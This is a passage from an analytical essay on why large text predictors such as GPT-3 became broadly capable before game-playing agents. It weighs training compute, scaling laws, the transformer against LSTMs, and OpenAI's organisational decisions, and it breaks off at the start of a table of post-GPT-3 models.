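These numbers are rough. OpenAI aimed for accuracy only within a factor of two or three, so AlphaGo Zero may have used as much compute as GPT-3. The AlphaStar figure depends on the assumed speed of the chips, and it covers the whole league, so one agent's share is only about 195. Training GPT-2 for even 20 passes through WebText would have used less than 3 per cent of OpenAI Five's total compute.

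Agents still clearly reached large amounts of training compute before text predictors did. AlphaGo Zero used nearly 300 times as much as BERT, which came a year later. None of the text systems in the table passed OpenAI Five until GPT-3, which used only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. So agents meet the first condition for a fair trial, which was to have as much training compute as the text predictors of the same year, and a shortage of compute can't explain why they were still narrow in 2019. They don't meet the second condition, an environment varied enough for broad skills to be useful, because all this compute went into Go, Dota and StarCraft.

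### What the agents' chips were doing

Two systems trained with the same total compute can do very different amounts of learning, because an agent has to use some of its compute to produce its own data. AlphaGo Zero simulated 1,600 lines of play to choose each move, and each line could require a pass through the network. Learning once from the resulting position took the equivalent of about three passes. Nearly all of AlphaGo Zero's computation therefore went into making training examples.

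The figure for OpenAI Five leaves out a similar expense. It covers only the graphics chips (GPUs) that adjusted the weights, which Berner and colleagues say made up roughly 30 per cent of the cost. Another 30 per cent went on GPUs that chose the heroes' actions, 30 per cent on ordinary processors (CPUs) that ran the game, and 10 per cent on overheads. The whole budget would have bought about 2,600 petaflop/s-days if it had all gone on GPUs for adjusting the weights. OpenAI was already spending on Dota at something like the scale of GPT-3, but most of the money went on playing the game rather than on learning from it.

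GPUs suit text prediction well because they multiply large matrices quickly. According to *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022), models with over 100 billion weights use the vast majority of their compute in large feed-forward layers, which consist of such multiplications. Dota's rules take up hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and OpenAI ran them on CPUs. In June 2017 every Dota experiment used more than 1,000 CPU cores, even though the experiments covered only the one-on-one game and used very small networks. But running the game did not hold the project back. In an email that OpenAI later published, Sutskever told Musk that the company had enough CPUs and needed ten times as many GPUs.

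Agents' data also goes out of date. Berner and colleagues found that learning slowed significantly when the agent trained on games played by a version of itself only a few minutes older. Using each piece of experience two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the agent from becoming competent. By contrast, OpenAI could train GPT-3 on Wikipedia three times over with only a little overfitting, where a model fits its training text better than new text.

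OpenAI could have trained a better Dota player with much less computation if it had known the right settings from the start. Over ten months, OpenAI changed the network and Valve changed the game, so the team repeatedly transferred the trained weights into an altered network, a procedure they called surgery. They later trained a second agent from scratch with the final settings. It used 150 petaflop/s-days, a fifth of the original total, and won over 98 per cent of its games against the original.

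The mismatch with hardware also varied by game. The rules of Go take very little computing, so AlphaGo Zero could use almost all its computing on its network, and in 2018 OpenAI called it the most visible public example of using many chips in parallel. Programmers can write simulators that run on GPUs, as they did for Craftax, a newer research game. The mismatch made agents several times more expensive and would have been a real burden in a richer simulation, but it doesn't look large enough to have made the agent route hopeless.

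### Returns that could be forecast

Before paying for a training run a hundred times larger than its last one, a company wants to know what it will get. For text predictors, researchers learned to answer part of that question with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to small runs that predict the error of a larger one.

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, reported an early set of such formulas from the Chinese company Baidu. They trained networks on larger and larger shares of the data in four fields: translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. The work took about 50 years of GPU time. In every field, once there was enough data to learn from, the error followed a power law:

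ε(m) = αm^β

Here m is the amount of training data, α is a constant, and β is a negative number that sets how quickly the error falls. β was −0.066 for predicting words and −0.35 for images, using the same kind of loss. Under a power law, halving the loss takes about seven times as much data with the image exponent and about 39,000 times as much with the word exponent.

By this measure, language was a very poor place to invest. Its advantages were that a great deal of text was available and that the curve was unusually regular. Two kinds of recurrent network with very different designs had almost exactly the same exponent. OpenAI was not the only group that knew how to forecast returns. More than two years before GPT-3, Hestness and colleagues at Baidu suggested using such curves to project how much computing a given accuracy would require. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization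 Error Across Scales* (2019) then modelled error as a function of both data and model size.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, working mostly at OpenAI, extended the method to transformers and to compute itself. If a laboratory divides its compute well between model size and data, and has enough text, they found that the next-token loss is about

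L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

with C in petaflop/s-days. A run of 36.4 petaflop/s-days should reach a loss of 8,500,000^0.050, or 2.22. With a hundred times as much, which is GPT-3's budget, the loss should be 85,000^0.050, or 1.76. That lowers the perplexity from about nine to about six. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11 per cent. The exact values depend on the vocabulary and the test text, so they are not a precise forecast of GPT-3's published loss, but the rate of improvement is what a laboratory needs for planning.

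GPT-3 and its smaller versions extended the trend by two orders of magnitude, and Brown and colleagues saw at most a slight departure from the power law. Researchers can rarely predict the main measurement of a project this size so well.

But customers don't pay for lower loss in itself. In the LAMBADA test, a model supplies the last word of a passage. Other researchers had noted that doubling a model's size gained only 1.5 per cent on this test, and argued that much larger hardware and datasets were "not the path forward". GPT-3 reached 86.4 per cent when the prompt included a few worked examples, over 18 points above the previous best. The same prompt format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 per cent, so nobody could have learned from that model that examples would help. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide qualitative changes. OpenAI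 could expect from the formula that GPT-3 would predict text better, but didn't know whether this would make it useful.

The formula also had a limit. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their equations would contradict one another at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, give or take a factor of ten, which they described as many orders of magnitude away. Four months later, GPT-3's training compute was within a factor of three of their central estimate. A cautious finance director could have read the paper as a reason to delay investment.

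### What Chinchilla corrected

In 2022 DeepMind researchers showed that OpenAI had been dividing its compute badly between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that, as compute (C) increases, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the data only as C^0.27, so a laboratory with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger and use only about twice as much text. The DeepMind paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that the two should grow at about the same rate. One of its methods gives 4.3 trillion tokens as the right amount for a model of GPT-3's size, about 14 times what OpenAI used, and another gives 12 trillion. Interpolating from the first method's results indicates that GPT-3's compute would have been better used to train a model with about 45 billion weights on 1.2 trillion tokens.

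DeepMind applied the correction in a model called Chinchilla. The figures in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) show that it used almost the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but had a quarter as many weights and was trained on four times as much text. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces much of the disagreement to the fact that the earlier team left out the embedding weights, which turn tokens into vectors. These make up a large share of a small model but very little of a big one, so leaving them out distorted the trend.

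OpenAI allocated its compute inefficiently and still got GPT-3, so success didn't depend on finding the best allocation first. A rival that allocated its compute better could have reached the same loss for less money. In that respect, the economic case for text was stronger than OpenAI knew when it paid for the training run.

### The missing forecast for agents

Agents had nothing comparable at the time, partly because game scores are hard to extrapolate. An agent may score zero for most of its training and then improve suddenly once it finds the first reward, and a thousand points can mean different things in different games. Next-token loss, by contrast, falls a little with almost every increase in scale.

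*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) avoids this problem by replacing the score with "intrinsic performance", defined as the least compute that any model in the same family needs to reach that score. Across a range of environments, this measure follows a power law in model size and in the number of interactions with the environment. Researchers can therefore use it to choose a network size for a given compute budget. But because intrinsic performance is measured in units of compute, the best performance grows with compute by definition. Funders care most about what score a larger compute budget will achieve, and predicting that still requires finding out how scores correspond to compute.

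As late as 2026, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* that reinforcement learning "has yet to find a guiding principle for predictable scaling". They then found scaling laws for one learning method in two games, Starpilot and Craftax. They replaced average score with a version of the Elo ratings used in chess, and accurately predicted the results of using up to 100 times as much compute. Kaplan and colleagues had already fitted a trend across eight orders of magnitude for language models.

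This difference would matter to anyone allocating a budget, but it is weaker evidence about the agents themselves. OpenAI Five improved with more compute even though nobody had a formula for it, and Sutskever had predicted the timing of the one-on-one result to within weeks. Researchers also had less reason to look for such laws after most of the money had moved to text. A law for Craftax predicts only how well an agent will play Craftax. Forecasts of loss were worth having for text because web text is so broad, and a better formula would not have given agents that breadth.

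### One model, many customers

A model's breadth also changes how a company recovers its costs. OpenAI Five could only play Dota, so any return had to come from Dota or publicity. GPT-3 could attempt a new task when a user described it or gave a few examples. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) notes that this ability saves retraining a model for every task.

A customer with only one task might still have done better with another model in 2020. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-3 answered 29.9 per cent correctly with a few examples in the prompt. T5 scored 34.5 per cent after fine-tuning, and it took about a tenth as much compute to train. On another test, TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 71.2 per cent and T5 scored 50.1. GPT-3's commercial appeal was that one model came close to specialised systems on many tasks and sometimes beat them.

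A language model is more economical when many people use it, because the training computation is spread over more tokens. Processing a token for a user takes about 2N operations, where N is the number of parameters, and training on D tokens takes about 6ND. Training GPT-3 therefore took about as much computation as processing 3D tokens, or 900 billion, for users. Training accounts for most of the total computation at low volumes, but only a minor part once customers have used several trillion tokens.

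A broadly capable agent would have had the same advantage, since one that could do the work of an accountant, a paralegal and a travel agent would have had plenty of buyers. Reuse therefore explains why investment would go to whichever route produced a broad system first, and why it would then be harder for the other to catch up, but it doesn't explain why text predictors became broad first.

### What several firms could afford

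By 2020, and probably for some time before, a big technology company could afford to train a large text predictor. In 2018 OpenAI believed that the hardware for the largest training runs cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy. The compute used for AlphaGo Zero in 2017 would have been enough to train a text predictor with about 84 billion weights, nearly half as many as GPT-3, on 300 billion tokens, assuming six operations per weight per token.

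According to emails that OpenAI published, Sutskever wanted in July 2017 to expand the company's cluster from 600 to 5,000 GPUs, at a cost of up to $12 million plus $5–6 million in running costs over the next year. If each GPU had sustained 4 trillion operations per second, about a third of the rated speed of a good graphics card that year, the full cluster could have done the arithmetic for training GPT-3 in six months. Splitting such a large model across thousands of cards also takes fast connections and software that OpenAI didn't yet have. But the estimate suggests that a lack of engineering and conviction was a bigger obstacle in 2017 than a lack of money.

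Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, Google's main AI research group, had about 100,000 GPUs and that Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. He was guessing about rivals in a request for funds, so these figures may be too high. Even a fifth of his figure for Google would have been four times the cluster he wanted. OpenAI also pointed out that companies used most of their neural-network computing to run finished models, which meant they could divert chips to training if they had a good enough reason. Electricity was a small expense. According to *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, training GPT-3 used 1,287 megawatt-hours, which would cost about $130,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

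Other companies also trained very large models. Before GPT-3 appeared, Microsoft had built Turing-NLG, a text predictor with 17 billion weights. Google built GShard, a translation model with 600 billion weights that uses only part of its network for each token and took about one forty-fifth as many processor-years to train as GPT-3. According to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by 2022 Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's Gopher were each trained with about 1.7 times GPT-3's compute, and Google's PaLM with about eight times.

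The later models are stronger evidence that other organisations could build a large text predictor than that they would have chosen to without GPT-3's example. LaMDA, Gopher and PaLM all came after GPT-3 had shown what such a model could do, and all came from companies under the same owner. Turing-NLG is better evidence because it preceded GPT-3, but it had only a tenth as many weights. Compute was cheap enough that at least three or four organisations could have paid for a large text predictor out of an ordinary research budget, so it is hard to believe that the world would have gone without one for another decade. The low cost doesn't establish which year one would have appeared, however. A company with DeepMind's resources could have trained something close to GPT-3 in 2018 if it had been willing to spend as much on predicting web pages as DeepMind had just spent on Go.

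## Would it have happened without the transformer?

OpenAI used the transformer for every GPT model, but earlier systems pretrained on text, including the sentiment neuron, ULMFiT and ELMo, used LSTMs. In a comparison in the GPT-1 paper, a pretrained LSTM averaged 69.1 on the paper's tasks, compared with 74.7 for the pretrained transformer and 59.9 for a transformer without pretraining. At that size, pretraining mattered more than the choice of network. It is much less clear that an LSTM, or some other design, could have taken text prediction as far as GPT-3.

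### What attention replaced

An LSTM carries information forward in a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every token. In simplified form:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the vector for the current token and hₜ₋₁ is the state after the previous one. To compute the thousandth state, a program needs the 999th, which depends on the 998th, and so on. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that calculating the weight adjustments means going through the same chain, so training time grows in proportion to the length of the text. A chip with thousands of processors can work on many texts at once, but fewer long texts fit in its memory. The hidden state also has a fixed size, and if a name from the first page matters on the third, it has to be preserved through every update in between.

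Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped the chain. In a transformer, each position produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The network compares every query with every key and uses the results to mix the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ)V

The rows of Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for all positions, and dₖ is the number of entries in each key. The softmax turns each row of comparisons into positive weights that add up to one. In "The dog that chased the cats was tired", the weights for "was" might be 0.9 on "dog" and 0.1 on "cats". The output would then be 0.9 times the value for "dog" plus 0.1 times the value for "cats". Attention connects two words in the same number of steps however far apart they are.

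To train a text predictor this way, the program sets the attention weights on later positions to zero. The network can then predict every token of a training text at once, without access to the tokens it is predicting. It still has to generate new text one token at a time, so the speedup is mainly in training.

The price is that attention compares all pairs of positions. Vaswani and colleagues give these costs for one layer, where n is the number of tokens, d is the length of each token's vector, and k is the number of neighbouring tokens that a convolution combines:

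| Layer | Operations, roughly | Steps that must run in order | Longest path between two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | n²d | Constant | Constant |
| Recurrent | nd² | n | n |
| Convolutional | knd² | Constant | logₖ n, with widening gaps between the inputs |

Attention needs fewer operations than recurrence when the number of tokens is smaller than the model's width. The base model in "Attention Is All You Need" has a width of 512. At that width, 100 tokens take about 5 million operations with attention and 26 million with recurrence, while 2,000 tokens take about 2 billion and 520 million. The transformer therefore does more arithmetic than a recurrent model on long texts, but it can do that arithmetic in parallel.

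### How large was the advantage?

On an English-to-German translation test, the larger transformer scored 28.4 on a standard scale, and Google's recurrent system scored 24.6. Both took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. A smaller transformer scored 27.3 with a seventh of that compute.

Kaplan and colleagues compared how well LSTMs and transformers with the same number of weights predicted web text in passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs did as well as the transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but did worse on later ones. So the transformer's advantage is partly speed and partly better use of distant words. Using distant words well matters a great deal for a model like GPT-3, which has to pick up a task from instructions and examples earlier in its prompt.

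The most direct measurement in terms of compute comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small transformers and LSTMs on the same web text and fitted a curve to the best loss that each design reached with a given amount of compute, C, in FLOP:

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid. Because the exponents differ, the gap between the designs widens as the models grow. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to get within 3.4 of the unavoidable loss, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. Extending the curves to the compute typical in 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times. A transformer built in the style of 2017 had an exponent of −0.089, so later refinements made little difference to the slope.

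We can turn the gap into a delay. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, developers would make up a factor of 77 in

ln 77 / ln 4.1 = 3.1 years

This estimate is too short for GPT-3, because the gap between LSTMs and transformers grows with scale. If we extend the curves for the LSTM and the 2017-style transformer to GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, an LSTM would need about 4,000 times as much compute to match the transformer. No company could have paid for that in 2020, and training compute takes almost six years to grow that much.

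The second figure is very rough because it extends curves from networks with fewer than 30 million weights to about a million times the compute. Over that distance, small errors in the exponents produce large errors in the estimate. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the exponents by a quarter, holding the loss at the low end of their data fixed, their estimate of all efficiency gains up to 2023 moved from 3,360-fold to as little as 485-fold or as much as 35,860-fold.

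The set-up could also bias the result in either direction. The texts were only 128 tokens long, which probably hid some of the transformer's advantage in using distant words. But the LSTM learned from stretches of only 32 tokens at a time, and researchers have put far less effort into tuning large LSTMs. A count of operations also leaves out the time chips spend waiting for the previous step to finish.

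Still, a delay of three to six years is long enough to cast doubt on the arrival claim. If the plain LSTM had been the only alternative to the transformer, someone might have built a very large text predictor by the early 2020s, but it would have been much weaker than GPT-3. The claim therefore depends on whether researchers would have found something better than the LSTM.

### How many people were trying to get rid of recurrence?

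A minimal change to history would remove the 2017 transformer paper but leave attention, which Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had introduced for translation in 2014. They added it to a recurrent network so that the network could draw on any word of the source sentence while producing the translation. According to *Attention Mechanism in Neural Networks* (2022), most of the work that followed modified this mechanism or applied it to other tasks.

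In 2016 Ankur Parikh and colleagues at Google used attention without recurrence to judge whether one sentence implies another. Jakob Uszkoreit co-wrote that paper, and "Attention Is All You Need", the transformer paper, credits him with proposing to replace recurrent networks with self-attention. The same idea moved from a small task to a large one within Google, so this wasn't an independent discovery. But the idea was already in print, and anyone else could have used it.

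Other laboratories were working on the same bottleneck. Vaswani and colleagues name three earlier designs that used convolutions to process all positions in parallel, including DeepMind's ByteNet and Facebook's ConvS2S. ConvS2S appeared a month before the transformer. It scored 25.16 on the German test, slightly above Google's recurrent system, with less than half the training compute. So by the spring of 2017, at least two companies had reason to think that recurrence would soon be replaced in translation. Without the transformer paper, the obvious next experiment was to rely more on attention, which ConvS2S already used to connect the two languages. Someone would very likely have done this within five years.

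If nobody had tried the transformer, the field might have built its text predictors from convolutions. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) gives some idea of how that would have gone. They trained over 100 models of ten designs, with 15 million to 40 billion weights, and measured how quickly each design improved with compute. The plain transformer improved fastest, with a slope of 0.54 against 0.32 for lightweight convolutions, although it was not the best at every size.

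The smallest convolutional model predicted text nearly as well as the smallest transformer, with a loss of 2.50 against 2.47. At two to three billion weights, the convolutional model's loss was 1.75 and the transformer's was 1.49. After fine-tuning, the large convolutional model scored 64.1 on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, and the large transformer scored 81.5. Tay and colleagues used a training recipe that closely followed T5's, which may have favoured transformers, and they tested no LSTMs. But the results suggest that a laboratory in 2018 could have chosen convolutions on good evidence and discovered that they scaled badly only after an expensive run.

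### Merity's other history

In *Single Headed Attention RNN*, Merity (2019) doubts that research would have stalled if "Attention Is All You Need" had never appeared. To show that the older approach was still viable, he took an LSTM he had designed before transformers became dominant, added a simple attention mechanism, and trained it on one graphics chip in about a day.

The test was to predict Wikipedia text one character at a time. Scores are in bits per character, the measure Shannon used, and lower is better. An attention head is one copy of the attention mechanism, and transformers have many.

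| Model | Attention heads | Weights (millions) | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merity's network, attention removed | 0 | 51 | 1.330 |
| Well-tuned LSTM | 0 | 48 | 1.195 |
| Mogrifier LSTM, a 2019 variant | 0 | 48 | 1.146 |
| Merity's network | 1 | 52 | 1.076 |
| Merity's network | 4 | 54 | 1.068 |
| 12-layer transformer | 24 | 44 | 1.11 |
| Transformer-XL, 12 layers | 160 | 41 | 1.06 |
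| Sparse Transformer | 240 | 95 | 0.99 |

Merity's network beat one transformer of similar size and came close to another, though the best transformers were clearly ahead. He argues that the field's preference for transformers was partly habit. Engineers write fast software for the designs that are already winning, so a researcher who tries something else starts with slower tools. In 2019, for example, he could find no well-supported fast version of the LSTM with layer normalization, a common way of stabilising training. He asks what LSTMs would have looked like if the field had put its engineering effort into them instead.

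The question is fair, but his results are better evidence for attention than for recurrence. Adding a single attention head lowered the score from 1.330 to 1.076. This somewhat overstates the effect, because he did not tune the network without attention, and other people's LSTMs did better. He showed that one head can provide most of the benefit of dozens at about 50 million weights. An LSTM with a little attention would still have depended on the idea from 2014. A good result at 50 million weights is also weak evidence about models with 175 billion, because the gap grew with scale in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

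### Recurrence with hindsight

Later work has been kinder to Merity's side. An ordinary LSTM has to run in order because each update applies a complicated function to the previous state. Suppose instead that the update is

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ

where aₜ and bₜ depend only on the input and not on the previous state. Two updates in a row give

h₂ = a₂a₁h₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

which has the same form as one. A program can therefore merge neighbouring updates in pairs, then merge the pairs, and get through 1,024 tokens in about ten rounds. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, trains in this way. It is a state-space model, a kind of network that keeps a fixed-size state like an LSTM but updates it by a rule simple enough to run in parallel.

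xLSTM is a descendant of the LSTM, developed by a group that includes Sepp Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's inventors. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared it with transformers built like Meta's Llama 2, using 672 training runs on models with 80 million to 7 billion weights. xLSTM reached a lower loss at every level of compute they tried, up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. The compute it needs also grows only in proportion to the length of the text, so it could use for extra weights the compute that the transformer used to compare pairs of tokens. Hochreiter and some of his co-authors work at NXAI, the company that develops xLSTM, so an independent replication would be useful. But the comparison extends to more than a quarter of GPT-3's training compute, which makes it far better evidence about large models than Merity's experiment.

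If the result holds, attention was not necessary for a good text predictor. The old LSTM's trouble lay in a particular kind of update, which researchers could have replaced without giving up recurrence. The result can't show that anyone would have done so by 2020. xLSTM's designers knew what they had to beat, alternated recurrent layers with the same kind of feed-forward layers that transformers use, and had years of other people's experience in training very large networks.

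In 2016, Merity and colleagues at Salesforce built the QRNN, a recurrent network that did most of its arithmetic for all positions at once. Merity calls it "basically a fast version of the LSTM". The idea of a recurrent network that suits parallel chips is therefore older than the transformer, and without the transformer, people would have had a strong reason to pursue it.

### Was it the chips?

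In a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. One of her examples is neural networks. Researchers had most of the basic ideas by the 1980s, but the networks became practical only when they could run on GPUs, chips originally developed for video games.

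*Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) attributes the recent path of machine learning partly to such lotteries. It also describes a case in which the transformer got credit that belonged to other engineering improvements. Transformers overtook convolutional networks at recognising images, but the convolutional networks became competitive again when researchers gave them some of the same improvements. Such comparisons become rare once a community has built its software and skills around one design.

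The transformer suits GPUs well. Vaswani and colleagues preferred their form of attention to Bahdanau's partly because it could use highly optimised matrix-multiplication code. "Lottery" is a slightly misleading word for this, because they knew what the chips were good at and designed for it. The luck came earlier, when the market for games produced cheap parallel chips instead of, say, chips that were very fast at sequential work.

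By 2017 all network designers were working with the same hardware, and ByteNet, ConvS2S and the QRNN all reduced sequential work, as the transformer did. Because of this hardware lottery, the LSTM's defeat is weaker evidence that it was a worse design, but it was also more likely that some parallel design would soon have replaced it. Given GPUs and the work already in print, the best guess is that text prediction would have been delayed by a year or two without the transformer paper, and that the three-to-six-year delay estimated for the plain LSTM is close to a worst case.

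### Transformers for agents

The transformer could have helped the agent route as well. DeepMind used one in AlphaStar to process the list of units on the StarCraft map, alongside an LSTM that kept track of the game over time. In 2021 Lili Chen, Kevin Lu and colleagues introduced the Decision Transformer, which takes a record of states, actions and rewards as a sequence and predicts the next action. To get good play, the user specifies a high total reward, and the network produces the actions that usually go with it. DeepMind's Gato, from 2022, was a single transformer that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm.

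The transformer's design favoured learning from existing sequences, though not text in particular, because a network can process every position at once only when the whole sequence is already available. An agent that learns by trial and error has to take one action and see the result before it can choose the next. The Decision Transformer and Gato avoided this by learning from recorded behaviour, much as a language model learns from recorded writing. Neither learned from scratch by trial and error, as AlphaZero did.

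Losing the transformer would therefore have set back text predictors more than agents. OpenAI Five beat the Dota champions with a network that was mostly an LSTM, trained with about twice the compute used for the largest T5. Agents like it would have been almost unchanged without the transformer, and even a short delay to text prediction would have given them a little longer to become broadly capable first.

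## Did one lab's decision to scale set the course?

By 2019 several companies had the text, chips and network designs to build something like GPT-3, but only OpenAI did. Its decision is therefore a good candidate for what Fletcher and Khan call a "leverage node", a small change with large later effects. The strongest argument for contingency is that a few people at one company took a risk their rivals could also have taken, and their public success attracted money and talent to language models. Soon almost nobody could find out what agents would have done with the same support.

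This argument fails if a rival would have scaled up language models a year later, since OpenAI's decision would then have changed only the timing. It also fails if funding would have returned to agents as soon as they looked better, since the early lead wouldn't have mattered much.

### A side project becomes the main programme

OpenAI's founders believed that AI was inevitable. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows Altman telling Musk in May 2015 that humanity almost certainly can't be stopped from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first. OpenAI was much less certain to exist in the form it took. On 11 December 2015, the day they announced it, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes", and Altman replied that Sutskever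 had just given his word.

Sutskever also began by valuing ideas over scale. In February 2016 he told Musk that AI lacked key ideas, that top people produce them, and that massive clusters "play a less important role". By July 2017, faster chips were central to his case to Musk.

The language work began well outside this plan. Steven Levy describes it in his *Wired* article *What OpenAI Really Wants* (2023), which draws on an email exchange with Alec Radford. Radford joined OpenAI in 2016 and wanted neural networks to hold a conversation. He trained a model on two billion Reddit comments, and it failed. His colleagues let him continue, and because he had little computing power, he switched to a narrower dataset of Amazon reviews, which led to the sentiment neuron. He told Levy that after the transformer appeared, he made more progress in two weeks than in the previous two years.

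The GPT-1 paper (2018) had four authors, the GPT-2 paper (2019) had six and the GPT-3 paper (2020) had 31, which gives a rough idea of how the project grew. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) presents Dario Amodei, then one of OpenAI's research leaders, as a main force behind the jump in scale from GPT-2 to GPT-3. OpenAI ended its work on Dota in 2019 and had closed its robotics team by 2021.

In 2020, Hao wrote in *The messy, secretive reality behind OpenAI's bid to save the world* that most of OpenAI's breakthroughs came from putting far more computing into innovations from other laboratories. Hao meant this partly as a criticism. If those innovations came from elsewhere, OpenAI's own contribution was its willingness to combine them at great expense, and a rival could have done the same without discovering anything new.

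### What the Dota project contributed

OpenAI's work on agents helped its language models more than the usual story of one route replacing another suggests. The engineer Szymon Sidor told Y Combinator, in answer to a question from Altman, that machine-learning science was "almost nonexistent" in the day-to-day Dota work, perhaps a few person-weeks. The rest was engineering. The team kept the learning algorithm as simple as possible and worked on running it at a larger scale. A lab that spends two years on this learns much of what it needs to train a large text predictor, even if it never reuses the game software.

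Some people at OpenAI also moved from reinforcement-learning agents to language models. Jakub Pachocki, who led research on OpenAI Five, later led the development of GPT-4 and became the company's chief scientist.

The project also changed what OpenAI's researchers believed. When the company introduced OpenAI Five in June 2018, it said that reinforcement-learning researchers, including its own, had generally expected such long games to require fundamentally new methods. It now thought they had underestimated existing algorithms run at sufficient scale. OpenAI learned this from agents and then applied it to text. GPT-1 came out the same month.

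It is harder to show that Dota brought in the money. Microsoft was already a partner in September 2016, when Altman sent Musk its offer of $60 million of computing for $10 million. Musk left the board in February 2018 and his donations stopped. Keach Hagey (2025), in *The Optimist*, a biography of Altman, traces Microsoft's later investment to a chance conversation that summer between Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investment, then beat the Dota champions, and in July announced $1 billion from Microsoft. GPT-2 had appeared that February, so Microsoft had at least two demonstrations to consider. The two companies had already been doing business for two years when Altman and Nadella met, so they would probably have found another occasion to discuss an investment without that chance conversation.

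Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022) estimates that computing for GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million (90 per cent interval: $5 million to $33 million). Including experiments and failed attempts, the estimate is $49 million ($15 million to $130 million). OpenAI has said that as a nonprofit it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. At $49 million, GPT-3 would have used more than a third of that money.

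This supports part of what OpenAI argued when Musk's lawsuit came to trial in 2026. The company said it had to go commercial to fund its research, according to Mint's *The messy courtroom drama over AI's biggest breakup*. A jury rejected Musk's suit that May, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, but the verdict doesn't settle what the research required. The argument is plausible for GPT-3, because OpenAI needed a new legal structure and one large investor to pay for the model, while Google could have paid for it without either.

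### A chatbot at Google and a large model at DeepMind

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google, worked on a chatbot in his spare time and gradually attracted colleagues to the project. In January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, Google described the result, a text predictor called Meena with 2.6 billion weights, trained on social media conversations. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022) lists Meena's training compute as 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's.

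Google was therefore already using compute on this scale. But it trained a model about one sixty-seventh the size of GPT-3, going over the same conversations more than a hundred times. A similar amount of compute could have trained a much larger general model on a broader collection of text with less repetition, but Google had no reason to think this would be worth doing.

Google's organisation also made such a run difficult. David Luan, who ran engineering at OpenAI before moving to Google, said on the *Latent Space* podcast in 2024 that Google Brain gave researchers credits to claim chips, so anyone who wanted an enormous run had to persuade many colleagues to give up their credits. OpenAI's managers, he said, could assign most of a cluster to one project. Luan co-authored the GPT-2 paper, so he may flatter OpenAI's approach, but his account fits what Google did with Meena.

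Google also chose not to release its chatbot. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2023 that executives repeatedly refused to let De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, who had joined the project, offer it to the public, saying it didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both men left in 2021. Meena's successor, LaMDA, had 137 billion weights when Google described it in detail in January 2022. Google didn't open a chatbot based on LaMDA to the public until March 2023, after ChatGPT had come out. Google earned most of its money from search, so it also had less to gain than OpenAI from a product that answered questions unreliably.

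DeepMind researchers were scaling up language models before GPT-3 was published. Geoffrey Irving, who moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, told Cottier that colleagues began this work soon after he arrived. They wanted the models for alignment research, particularly on schemes in which people supervise an AI system by communicating with it. GPT-3 then added "an organizational push". DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion weights, in November and December 2020 and published it a year later.

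Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, about 14 months before DeepMind finished Gopher, which performed better. The gap looks shorter when measured from the GPT-3 paper, which came out only seven months before Gopher was finished. OpenAI's staff still felt at risk of being overtaken. One senior member told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the company had delayed the paper for months, and that waiting was stressful because it would be damaging if somebody else published first.

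### How soon would someone else have built it?

The models that followed GPT-3 are the closest we have to a test of whether such a model would have been built without OpenAI. Last Week in AI's *GPT-3 is No Longer the Only Game in Town* lists several of them with their sizes. But counting them overstates how many groups would have built one without GPT-3's example.

| Model | Organisation | Made public | Weights (billions) | Relation to GPT-3 |
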